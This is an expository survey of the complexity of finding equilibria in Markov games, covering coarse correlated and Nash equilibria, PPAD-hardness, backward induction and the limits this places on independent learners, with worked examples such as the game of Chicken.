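# Computational limits on multi-agent reinforcement learning: when no polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium, even under central control

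## Markov games, equilibria and the meaning of polynomial time

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, so there is usually no single best behaviour to learn. The usual goal is an equilibrium, a pattern of joint behaviour in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Programs built with these methods approach or surpass human play in Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy. The standard mathematical model is the Markov game, also called the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953.

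Complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Some kinds of equilibrium in Markov games are easy to compute. For others, no algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game, provided that a well-studied family of problems called PPAD is as hard as most researchers believe. The main negative results hold even when a single computer has the full description of the game and controls every player. Small differences in definition determine which problems are easy and which are hard, so the definitions come first.

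### Two versions of the Markov game

Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, work with the finite-horizon version. It has m players, a finite set of S states, a horizon of H steps, and a finite set of actions for each player. At step h, in state s, all players choose actions at the same time, which gives a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₘ). Player i then receives the reward Rᵢₕ(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a). The first state follows a fixed distribution μ. One run of H steps is an episode, and learning takes place over many episodes. If σ denotes the way all players behave together, its value to player i is the expected total reward of an episode:

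Vᵢ(σ) = E[ Rᵢ₁(s₁, a₁) + Rᵢ₂(s₂, a₂) + … + Rᵢₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ], with the last term at h = H.

Foster and colleagues scale each reward to lie between −1/H and 1/H. The total reward then lies between −1 and 1, so an error of a given size is the same fraction of that range in a long game as in a short one.

The discounted version has no last step. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, define the value of a joint policy π to player i, starting from state s, as

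Vᵢ(π, s) = (1 − γ) · E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ],

where rₕ is player i's reward at step h. The factor 1 − γ keeps the value in the same range as a single reward. With γ = 1/2, half of the weight falls on the first step and a quarter on the second.

The rewards after step H together carry weight γᴴ, which is at most ε once H reaches log(1/ε)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is about 461 steps. A discounted game is therefore almost the same as a finite-horizon game of that length, as long as the players may use different policies at different steps. If they must use the same policy at every step, the two games are no longer nearly equivalent, and much of the hardness comes from this restriction.

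A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the model behind ordinary reinforcement learning. A Markov game with one state and one step is a normal-form game, a one-shot game fully described by its payoff tables.

### What a policy may depend on

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Policies differ in what information they may use, and joint policies also differ in how the players' random choices are related.

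| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Stationary | The choice depends only on the current state |
| Markov | The choice depends on the current state and, in a finite-horizon or nonstationary policy, the step number |
| History-dependent | The choice may use everything the player has observed in the episode: states, its own actions, its own rewards |
| Product | The players randomise independently of one another |
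| Correlated Markov | At each state (and step) a joint distribution over all players' actions, with a fresh draw each time |
| Mixture of product policies | One draw before the episode selects a product policy, which the players then follow to the end |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, since both allow correlation. A correlated Markov policy makes a fresh draw at each step, whereas a mixture makes one initial draw that selects the policy for the whole episode. That initial draw can link behaviour at different states and on different visits to the same state, so even a mixture of stationary policies is not in general a stationary Markov policy, as Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*.

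Memory can help a deviating player when the opponent chooses at random between Markov policies at the start of the game. Suppose two players play matching pennies ten times, and the opponent shows either heads every round or tails every round, with equal probability. Both of these policies are Markov. A player who looks only at the state and the step number wins five rounds on average, while a player with memory can guess in the first round, infer the opponent's policy from the reward, and win 9.5 on average. Memory does not help against a single Markov joint policy, because the other players are then a fixed part of the environment and the deviator faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

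### Nash equilibrium and coarse correlated equilibrium

Write σ₋ᵢ for the behaviour of everyone except player i. A product policy σ is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative policy σᵢ′ of that player,

Vᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(σ) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0 the equilibrium is exact. A coarse correlated equilibrium, or CCE, satisfies the same inequality without having to be a product policy. A joint policy P, correlated in any way, is an ε-approximate CCE if

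max over σᵢ′ of Vᵢ(σᵢ′, P₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(P) ≤ ε for every player i.

Suppose a mediator draws joint behaviour from P and tells each player its own part. A player who deviates must commit to σᵢ′ before hearing its part, while the others follow P. The Nash equilibria are exactly the CCEs that are product policies, so every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, but a CCE need not be a Nash equilibrium.

The correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, lies between the two. Each player hears its recommended action before deciding whether to follow it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses rock-paper-scissors to show how this differs from a CCE. Suppose the mediator always tells both players to show the same sign, choosing each sign a third of the time. Both earn 0, and neither could earn more by committing to a fixed sign, because the opponent shows each sign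 equally often. This is a CCE but not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to show rock knows that the opponent will show rock too, and gains by switching to paper. Every correlated equilibrium is a CCE, so a proof that some kind of CCE is hard to find also applies to the corresponding kind of correlated equilibrium.

In a game with many states, an equilibrium is perfect if no player can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state, including states that are rarely or never reached in play. It is non-perfect if no player can gain on average by deviating when the starting state is drawn from the distribution μ. Every perfect equilibrium also meets the non-perfect condition, so showing that non-perfect equilibria are hard to find is the stronger result.

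These equilibria always exist. Every finite discounted game has a perfect Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, by results of Shapley and of Arlington Fink, and that equilibrium is also an example of every weaker kind. The only open question was how long it takes to find one.

### A worked example: Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. Each cell gives the row driver's payoff first.

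| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver independently swerves with probability 2/3 and earns 14/3 on average, or about 4.67. The drivers crash one time in nine in this equilibrium.

Now suppose a traffic light picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3. Each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. A driver who ignores the light faces an opponent who swerves with probability 2/3. Committing to swerve then gives (2/3)·6 + (1/3)·2 ≈ 4.67, and committing to go straight gives (2/3)·7 + (1/3)·0 ≈ 4.67. Both are less than 5, so the light's distribution is a CCE. Each driver swerves as often as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and gets a third of a point more only because coordination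 removes the crash.

Such a mixture is easy to find because it only has to satisfy a few linear inequalities. Let w be the probability that both drivers swerve, x that only the row driver swerves, y that only the column driver swerves, and z that they crash. If the row driver commits to going straight, it gains 1 when both would have swerved and loses 2 when it alone would have swerved, so the commitment raises its expected payoff unless w ≤ 2x. If it commits to swerving, it loses 1 when only the column driver would have swerved and gains 2 when they would have crashed, which gives 2z ≤ y. The same conditions for the column driver are w ≤ 2y and 2z ≤ x. A mixture is a CCE exactly when it satisfies these four inequalities and its probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1.

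All of them are linear, and a problem of this type is a linear program. The same recipe works for any normal-form game. There is one unknown σ(a) for each joint action a, and one inequality for each player i and each action aᵢ′ to which it might commit:

Σₐ σ(a) · [ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) ] ≤ 0,

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that a computer can solve linear programs in polynomial time. One can even ask for the best CCE by some linear measure. In Chicken the highest total payoff is 10.5, at w = 1/2 and x = y = 1/4, against 9.33 for the best Nash equilibrium.

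The linear program does not extend to Nash equilibrium, because the drivers must also randomise independently. In the four unknowns, this condition is wz = xy, which is not linear. The set of solutions is also no longer convex. For example, the midpoint of the two equilibria in which one driver yields is x = y = 1/2, which is a CCE, but drivers who randomise independently cannot produce it. In two-player zero-sum games, however, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a linear program does find a Nash equilibrium.

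### Regret, and why its absence is an equilibrium

Learners do not usually solve linear programs. They play, look back, and shift towards what would have worked better. The measure of success is regret. Suppose the players use the joint product policies σ⁽¹⁾, …, σ⁽ᵀ⁾ over T episodes. Player i's regret is the gap between what its best single policy would have earned against the others' actual policies and what it did earn:

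Regᵢ(T) = max over σᵢ′ of Σₜ [ Vᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾) − Vᵢ(σ⁽ᵗ⁾) ].

In a Markov game, the maximum is over history-dependent policies unless an author restricts it. A sequence is "no-regret" if Regᵢ(T)/T tends to zero for every player i.

No-regret and CCE are the same thing seen from two sides, and the proof takes a few lines. Let M be the even mixture that picks an episode t at random from 1 to T and plays σ⁽ᵗ⁾. The value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts, so Vᵢ(M) = (1/T) Σₜ Vᵢ(σ⁽ᵗ⁾). For any fixed alternative σᵢ′ the same averaging gives Vᵢ(σᵢ′, M₋ᵢ) = (1/T) Σₜ Vᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾). Subtract the first equation from the second and maximise over σᵢ′:

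max over σᵢ′ of [ Vᵢ(σᵢ′, M₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(M) ] = Regᵢ(T)/T.

By the equation above, M is an ε-approximate CCE if and only if every player's regret is at most εT.

Chicken illustrates the equality. If the drivers play each of the three safe outcomes once, the row driver earns 6 + 2 + 7 = 15. Against the same opponent moves, always swerving or always going straight would have earned 14. The regret is therefore −1, or −1/3 per episode, which matches 4.67 − 5.

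In normal-form games, this equivalence lets players reach an approximate CCE without communicating. Simple rules such as Hedge, which gives more weight to actions that have done well so far, keep each player's regret over T rounds within a constant multiple of √T for a fixed number of actions, whatever the opponents do. Average regret therefore shrinks like 1/√T, and the mixture of the players' joint strategies across rounds is an approximate CCE.

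### Backward induction

A Markov game can be written as a normal-form game in which each action is an entire policy, but this form is impractical for computation. With 10 states, 10 steps and two actions, a player has 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) deterministic Markov policies, and far more that depend on history. A linear program with one variable for every combination of the players' policies would be too large for a computer to store.

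Working from the end of the game avoids the explosion. At the last step there is no future, so each state s is a plain normal-form game with payoffs Rᵢₕ(s, a) at h = H. Solve the linear program for a CCE of that game, record the resulting joint distribution as the policy at that state and step, and record what each player earns from it as Vᵢₕ(s). Then move one step back. With values for step h + 1 in hand, the payoffs at step h are

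Qᵢₕ(s, a) = Rᵢₕ(s, a) + Σ over s′ of Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ,ₕ₊₁(s′),

that is, the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. Solve again for a CCE at every state, and continue to step 1. The whole computation takes S·H linear programs. In the example with 10 states and 10 steps that is a hundred programs, each with four unknowns if there are two players.

The result is a perfect CCE of the whole game in Markov policies, which can be shown by working backwards from the last step. Suppose that from step h + 1 onwards no deviation can earn player i more than Vᵢ,ₕ₊₁ at any state. A player who deviates at step h then earns at most the largest expected Qᵢₕ that a single fixed action can secure, and the CCE inequality at that state caps this at Vᵢₕ(s). The assumption therefore holds at step h too and, by repetition, at step 1. Remembering past play doesn't help the deviator, because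 the others' behaviour depends only on the state and the step. In practice, a program rounds the values as it goes to keep the numbers short. The small errors add up over the H steps, so the result is usually stated for approximate equilibria.

The equilibrium players use late in a game affects how they play earlier. For example, Chicken could be preceded by a step in which each driver either enters the road or stays out, with both earning 4 unless both enter. If the later step uses the even mixture, entering together is worth 5 to each driver, and both enter. If it uses the equilibrium in which the row driver goes straight, the column driver expects only 2 from entering and stays out. Backward induction handles this dependence by fixing the later behaviour before solving the earlier step.

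A stationary policy offers no such order, because it must prescribe the same behaviour at every visit to a state, and a discounted game has no last visit. The payoffs of the one-step game at s include the value of future visits to s, which depends on the behaviour the algorithm is trying to choose. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard even with two players, while a nonstationary Markov CCE is easy to compute by the method just given. Foster and colleagues proved that it is also hard to find a CCE that is a uniform mixture of a limited number of product policies, although an unrestricted CCE of the same game is easy to compute. As Farina and colleagues put it, tractability in Markov games "depends sharply on the policy class".

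### What counts as fast

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size, n. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Whether an algorithm meets this definition depends on what counts as the input.

The input for a Markov game is a list of all rewards and transition probabilities, written in binary. Foster and colleagues define the size of a game as the largest of four numbers: the number of states, the largest number of actions available to any player, the horizon, and the number of bits in the longest reward or probability. When the number of players is fixed, the length of the full description is at most a fixed power of this size. Otherwise, the description grows exponentially with the number of players. A table for 20 players with two actions each has more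 than a million joint actions, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the table's length may still be too slow to use.

How a game is written down can determine how hard its equilibria are to compute. The linear program for correlated equilibrium is fast because the payoff table lists every action. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) studies polytope games, where each player picks a point from a region described by linear inequalities. A short list of inequalities can describe a region with exponentially many corners. The paper proves that computing an approximate correlated equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete, and so exactly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The textbook contrast between easy correlated equilibria and hard Nash equilibria therefore holds for games with explicit payoff tables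 but not for polytope games.

The specification also includes the accuracy ε. Some hardness results hold for a constant ε, whatever the size of the game, while others hold only when ε shrinks as a power of the size, such as 1/n. Hardness for constant ε is stronger because it rules out fast algorithms even for less accurate answers.

### Reductions, and why NP is the wrong yardstick

Complexity theorists usually compare the difficulty of problems using reductions, and rarely prove outright that a problem is hard. A reduction from problem X to problem Y consists of two fast algorithms, one that turns any instance of X into an instance of Y and one that turns any solution of that Y instance back into a solution of the original. A fast algorithm for Y then gives a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. To show that equilibria are hard to find, researchers start with a problem already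 thought to be hard and turn each instance of it into a game whose equilibria can be quickly converted into solutions of that instance.

The most familiar hard problems are the NP-hard ones. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. One of the hardest problems in NP is satisfiability, which is deciding whether some setting of true and false makes a logical formula true. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) presents an argument by Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou that finding a Nash equilibrium almost certainly cannot be proved NP-hard by reducing satisfiability to it.

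Suppose such a reduction existed, and take an unsatisfiable formula. The first algorithm turns it into a game, which has a Nash equilibrium because every game does. Given that equilibrium, the second algorithm must output "no", since there is no satisfying assignment to return. Anyone given the equilibrium could then confirm that the formula is unsatisfiable by building the game, checking that the equilibrium is valid, and running the second algorithm to get "no". The equilibrium would therefore be a short proof of unsatisfiability. Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a proof, so NP would equal co-NP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

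The mismatch is between a problem that may have no solution and one that always has one. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, notes that the question "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is trivial because the answer is always yes, so all the difficulty is in finding one. Problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check form the class TFNP. Nobody has found a hardest problem for TFNP as a whole, apparently because its members have solutions for unrelated reasons. For example, the proof that every integer has a factorisation uses number theory, while the proof that every game has an equilibrium uses topology. Papadimitriou proposed sorting these problems by the kind of argument that guarantees a solution.

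### PPAD and the end of the line

The class PPAD is based on one such argument, which follows a path. Its defining problem, End-of-a-Line, takes as input two small circuits that act on n-bit strings. For each string, one circuit computes a successor and the other a predecessor, and either may return nothing. An arrow runs from v to w when w is the successor of v and v is the predecessor of w. Each string then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. The all-zeros string has no predecessor, so it starts a path. The task is to find any other string where a path starts or ends.

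The path from the all-zeros string must end somewhere, because there are finitely many strings and the path cannot revisit one. Returning to the all-zeros string would give it an incoming arrow, and returning to any other string on the path would give that string two, neither of which is allowed.

With three bits, the arrows might run 000 → 101 → 011 and 110 → 111, with the other three strings in a loop. The solutions are 011, 110 and 111, and finding any one of them is enough. Eight strings are quick to inspect, but a hundred bits give about 10³⁰ strings, while the circuits can still be small enough to print on a page. Following the path always leads to a solution, but it may take an exponential number of steps, and no one has found a general shortcut.

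A problem belongs to PPAD if it is in TFNP and reduces to End-of-a-Line. It is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Unlike NP-hardness, PPAD-hardness is compatible with a guaranteed solution, since every instance of End-of-a-Line has one.

Nash equilibrium fits this description closely. Nash's existence proof uses Brouwer's theorem, that every continuous map from a cube or simplex to itself has a fixed point. The standard combinatorial proof of Brouwer's theorem follows a path through a fine subdivision of the space until it reaches a cell near a fixed point. For two-player games, the Lemke–Howson algorithm is a practical version of this method. It moves from one candidate to the next until it reaches an equilibrium, but it takes exponentially many steps on the worst games.

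Proving the converse, that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, took longer. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved it for games with four players, and others soon extended the proof to three. Many researchers still hoped for a fast algorithm for two players, since a two-player game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) then proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that the two-player problem is also PPAD-complete. In their construction, the probabilities in a player's mixed strategy encode the values on the wires of a circuit. The payoffs make it unprofitable to violate a gate, so the probabilities in any equilibrium must encode values consistent with every gate.

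Chen and colleagues showed that the problem remains PPAD-complete even for approximate equilibria with accuracy n⁻ᶜ, for every constant c > 0, where n is the number of actions. For constant accuracy ε, an algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta runs in time n raised to a multiple of (log n)/ε², which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Hardness claims at constant accuracy in normal-form games therefore need a stronger assumption.

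All of this assumes that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. The evidence for that assumption is good but indirect, and proving it would also prove that P differs from NP, since solutions to PPAD problems are easy to check. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that even OpenAI's release of solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026 did not bring the P versus NP question closer to being settled.

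A normal-form game is a Markov game with one state and one step, so the intractability of computing a Nash equilibrium in normal-form games carries over to general Markov games. Linear programming finds a CCE in polynomial time in the one-step case, and backward induction does so in the finite-horizon case. Research on Markov games has therefore concentrated on CCE and on which additional requirements on its form make it as hard to compute as a Nash equilibrium.

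## Why a limit on centralised algorithms also limits independent learners

In independent learning, each agent runs its own program. The agent chooses a policy for the next episode, plays, and sees only the states, its own actions and its own rewards. It has no access to the other agents' policies, losses, value functions or random bits (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026, *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*). Independent learning is attractive in practice because total computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and because designers can often reuse single-agent software.

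A central computer that knows the game and controls every player has none of these handicaps, but negative results about such computers also apply to independent learners, by a short simulation argument.

### The simulation argument

Suppose that independent learners always reach low regret within T episodes, where T is polynomial in the size of the game, and that each agent does a polynomial amount of work per episode. One computer can then reproduce the whole process by running every agent's program and simulating the environment. In each episode, it draws the first state, then repeatedly collects an action from each program, looks up the rewards and draws the next state. It gives each program only what that agent would have seen, and records each agent's policy for the episode. After T episodes, it has the same list of joint policies that separate agents would have produced with the same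 random draws.

If three agents learn over 10,000 episodes of 50 steps, and each uses 1,000 operations per step, simulating their computation takes 1.5 billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. In general, the simulation must carry out all the agents' computation and run the environment, and both take polynomial time. So if no centralised algorithm can produce such a list in polynomial time, no group of independent learners can either.

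The argument applies only to efficient agents. If an agent computes for exponential time between episodes, the simulation also takes exponential time and does not contradict the hardness result. If agents choose actions at random, the simulation is a randomised algorithm. To rule out such agents, one must assume that PPAD-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithm, which is slightly stronger than assuming they have no fast deterministic one.

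The computer must also be able to simulate the game. With a fixed number of players, it can read the full table of rewards and transition probabilities. With many players, that table is too long to read, so researchers let the algorithm look up one entry at a time, and they count the lookups. A real environment, such as a warehouse full of robots, may have no table at all, but the limit still applies to any learning algorithm that is guaranteed to work in every Markov game, because those games include ones with a table.

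Finally, a solution to the central problem must be the kind of object that the learners produce. For example, proving that the CCE with the highest total reward is hard to find would not limit learners that only need to find some CCE. But if any CCE counts as a solution, the problem is too easy to imply a limit, because backward induction solves it.

Independent agents randomise separately within each episode, so their joint policy in that episode is a product policy. Their past observations are correlated because they visited the same states together, but this affects only which product policies they play. Low regret for every agent amounts to an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), so Foster and colleagues give the central computer the task of finding, by any method, T product policies whose even mixture is an ε-approximate CCE.

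Each policy on the list also needs a short description. A Markov policy can be written as a table with one entry for each step, state and action. A table for a history-dependent policy would have to cover exponentially many histories, so Foster and colleagues instead require a small circuit that takes a history and returns the probabilities of the next action. Efficient learners meet this requirement because each agent's own program, fixed at the start of the episode, computes these probabilities.

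However, a fast centralised algorithm does not guarantee a fast independent one, because independent learners know less about the game. If they all had its full description, each could run the same deterministic algorithm and play its own part of the answer without communicating. But they usually start without the transition probabilities and never see the other players' payoffs. They also lack the shared random bits needed to carry out a correlated policy, such as the traffic light in Chicken.

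### Learning against an adversary

Several older negative results concern a single learner whose opponents may behave arbitrarily. In a normal-form game, Hedge keeps the learner's regret low against any opponents. In a Markov game, keeping regret low is much harder because the opponents also influence the next state.

The standard proof starts from a problem called learning parity with noise, in which a learner tries to find a secret set of positions in a string of n bits. The learner receives random strings, each with a label. A correct label is 0 if the number of ones in the secret positions is even and 1 if it is odd. For the secret set {1, 3, 4} and the string 10101, the secret positions contain two ones, so the correct label is 0. If all labels are correct, roughly n examples give enough linear equations to find the set by elimination. If a random third of the labels are wrong, elimination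 fails because adding equations also combines their errors. The fastest method known in 2023 took time exponential in n/log n, according to *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023). Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that the problem is hard.

*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) turns each labelled string into a small maze with two parallel tracks, a and b. The learner starts on track a. At position i, it may switch tracks if the i-th bit is 1 and must stay on its track if the bit is 0. Its loss at the end is the label if it finishes on track a, and 1 minus the label if it finishes on track b.

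Each set S of positions defines a fixed policy, which is to switch whenever possible at the positions in S and nowhere else. This policy switches once for each 1 the string has at a position in S, so it finishes on track b exactly when the number of such 1s is odd. On the string 10101 with S = {1, 3, 4}, it switches at position 1, switches back at position 3, cannot switch at position 4, and finishes on track a. Its cost is 0 if the parity of the string's bits in S matches the label and 1 if not. Every possible secret set has such a policy, and a learner with low regret must do almost as well as the best of them. An efficient no-regret algorithm for these mazes would therefore be an efficient algorithm for learning noisy parities.

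This works only if the adversary controls both the maze and the costs. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that efficient algorithms exist when the mazes are random and only the costs are adversarial, and they give one for adversarial mazes with random costs.

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, Bai, Jin and Yu (2020) rebuilt the maze as a two-player zero-sum Markov game with two states per step and two actions per player. The opponent plays the string one bit at a time, then plays the label as its last action. The learner changes track when both players choose action 1, and receives a reward of 1 at the end if its track matches the label. With a third of the labels wrong, the policy for the true set averages 2/3 per episode, while the policy for any other set averages 1/2. Finding a near-best reply to this opponent is therefore as hard as learning noisy parities. The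 opponent can fix all its actions before each episode, so it need not react to the learner.

Yet a central controller can solve this game immediately. The opponent in the proof ignores the final state and plays the action set by the label. An opponent that minimises the learner's reward would instead look at the final state and choose the action that gives a reward of 0 there. The learner then gets 0 whatever it does, neither player can gain by changing its behaviour, and both have zero regret from the first episode. The learner's problem was hard only because the opponent was not playing an equilibrium strategy. Bai and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find approximate Nash equilibria in every two-player zero-sum Markov game when one designer writes both players' programs.

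### When computing power does not help

Other results about adversaries don't need to assume that some problem is hard to compute, because the learner lacks information. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that cannot see its opponent's actions in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*. Their construction works like a combination lock with H binary digits, and the learner earns a high reward only if it enters every digit correctly. The opponent scrambles the state at each step, so the states look like coin flips whether or not the digits so far are right. The learner finds out nothing until the end of the episode and can only try combinations, of which there are about a billion for 30 digits.

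Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, then studied whether a learner does better with more information about the opponent. The table combines the two sets of results for K episodes of H steps, with S states and A joint actions. It omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| What the learner sees | Policies it competes with | Opponent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
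| Only states and its own rewards | Markov | A new Markov policy each episode | At least min(√(2ᴴK), K) |
| Opponent's actions | Markov | One fixed history-dependent policy | At least min(K, 2ᴴ) |
| Opponent's actions | Markov | Random choice among H Markov policies | At least min(K, 2ᴴ)/H |
| Opponent's whole policy, after each episode | Markov | Anything | At most √(H⁴S²AK) |
| Opponent's whole policy, after each episode | History-dependent | Markov policies | At least min(K, 2ᴴ) |

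The lower bound in the last row comes from a game with a single state. The opponent picks all its actions by coin flips before each episode, and the learner earns 1 if its final action matches the opponent's and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are 20 steps per episode and 1,000 episodes. The learner can only guess, so it wins about 500 episodes. The opponent's first 19 actions can form more than half a million sequences, so hardly any sequence occurs twice. A policy chosen in hindsight could therefore use those 19 actions to look up the twentieth and win nearly all 1,000 episodes. The learner's regret is about 500, even though it could not have expected to do better by playing differently.

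This example shows how demanding the benchmark becomes once it includes history-dependent policies. The example also depends on the opponent's randomness. If both players ran a sensible learning algorithm, neither would have a reason to set a different 19-digit code in every episode.

Liu and colleagues also proved a computational limit for the easiest version of the problem. The learner knows the game, its regret is measured only against Markov policies, and its opponent draws a policy from a known list of about H Markov policies and reveals it after each episode. Even then, a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order K¹⁻ᶜ, for some constant c > 0, would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP. The proof reduces satisfiability to finding the best single Markov policy against the whole list. Finding equilibria is almost certainly not NP-hard, but this problem can be because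 the opponent's behaviour is part of the input. A central controller chooses that behaviour itself and can avoid the difficult mixtures of policies.

### Private payoffs and communication

A separate line of work in economics and computer science studies players that know their own payoffs but not those of the others. A learning process is "uncoupled" if each player's rule depends only on its own payoffs and the play it has observed. This restriction matters for Nash equilibrium because a player's equilibrium probabilities can depend entirely on someone else's payoffs. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, the row driver swerves with probability 2/3, which leaves the column driver indifferent between its two actions. If the column driver's payoff for going straight against a swerving opponent rises from 7 to 8, the row driver's equilibrium probability of swerving falls to 1/2, even though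 its own payoffs have not changed.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that uncoupled processes do not always lead to Nash equilibrium. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) explains that their result concerns players that do not remember the history of play. Players with memory can reach an approximate equilibrium by searching through candidate strategies until one passes a test, but this takes a very large number of rounds. Researchers then studied how many rounds any uncoupled process needs.

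In 2004, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm observed that this is a question about communication. Suppose two people each hold one player's payoff table and want to find an equilibrium while exchanging as few bits as possible. They can imitate any uncoupled process by announcing their actions in each round, which takes about log N bits per player when each player has N actions. Conversely, players in a repeated game can send messages through their actions. The number of rounds needed to find an equilibrium therefore equals the number of bits needed, up to a logarithmic factor.

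Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein used this link in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016). They proved that for some constant c > 0 and every sufficiently small constant accuracy ε, the two parties must exchange at least on the order of Nᶜ bits to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* concludes that no uncoupled process can reach such an equilibrium in every two-player game in fewer than polynomially many rounds.

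This bound is unconditional, but it doesn't apply to a central controller, which holds both payoff tables and so needs only to compute, not communicate. The bound also doesn't rule out learning in polynomial time, because Nᶜ is a polynomial. One player could use its actions to transmit its entire table of N² payoffs, suitably rounded, and the other could then compute an equilibrium and transmit the answer. The transmission takes only polynomial time, so if the whole procedure takes longer than that in a two-player game, the reason is the computation.

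The bound also applies only to Nash equilibrium, not to correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). No-regret players reach an approximate correlated equilibrium of a normal-form game in few rounds relative to the size of the payoff tables. Private payoffs therefore do not explain why a CCE should be hard to learn in a Markov game.

### Agents that all run the same algorithm

These results leave open what happens when every agent in a Markov game uses the same learning algorithm. To reach an equilibrium, each agent needs low regret only against the agents it meets. Bai and colleagues wrote that their parity result rules out finding Nash equilibria efficiently by running a no-regret algorithm for each player, but this holds only for algorithms whose guarantee covers every possible opponent. Tian and colleagues state that their lower bound does not apply to self-play, where the designer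 specifies the behaviour of both players.

In normal-form games the difference is large. When all players use suitable algorithms of the same kind, average regret shrinks like 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, instead of the 1/√T that Hedge guarantees against any opponent. Ignoring those factors and constants, reaching an average regret of 0.001 takes a thousand rounds instead of a million. This is possible because the algorithms change their strategies gradually, so the last round's payoffs are a good forecast of the next round's. "Optimistic" learning rules use this forecast in each update, though an adversary could make it wrong every time.

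Some results suggested that Markov games might benefit in a similar way. In the V-learning algorithm, agents play independently for many episodes and then use shared random bits to extract a CCE from the record of their play. It was unclear whether the independent play already had low regret, which would have made the shared bits unnecessary. Liad Erez and colleagues had also found an algorithm that gives every agent sublinear regret in self-play, provided that regret counts only deviations to Markov policies.

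In 2023, Foster and colleagues asked whether an efficient algorithm, run independently by every agent in a Markov game, can guarantee each agent sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T. Their general question included regret against history-dependent deviations. A suitable sequence of policies always exists, because agents that play a Nash equilibrium in every episode have no regret, so PPAD is the natural class to compare the problem with.

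The designer writes every agent's program, so the simulation argument applies in full. To establish a negative answer, it is therefore enough to prove that one computer cannot find a short list of suitable product policies in polynomial time. Foster and colleagues proved this first for Markov policies and then for history-dependent ones.

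## Why stationary equilibria are hard in turn-based games

A year earlier, Daskalakis and colleagues had studied a simpler target than a list of product policies. Their target was a single stationary policy, which fixes how the players behave at each state regardless of the time. Stationary policies are the standard target in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a single agent in a discounted environment always has an optimal one, and algorithms can learn a near-optimal one in polynomial time. They are also short to write down, since they need only one distribution per state.

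The hardness proof uses turn-based games. In these games, as in chess and Go, only one player, called the controller, acts at each state. All players may receive rewards at that state, but only the controller's action affects the rewards and the next state.

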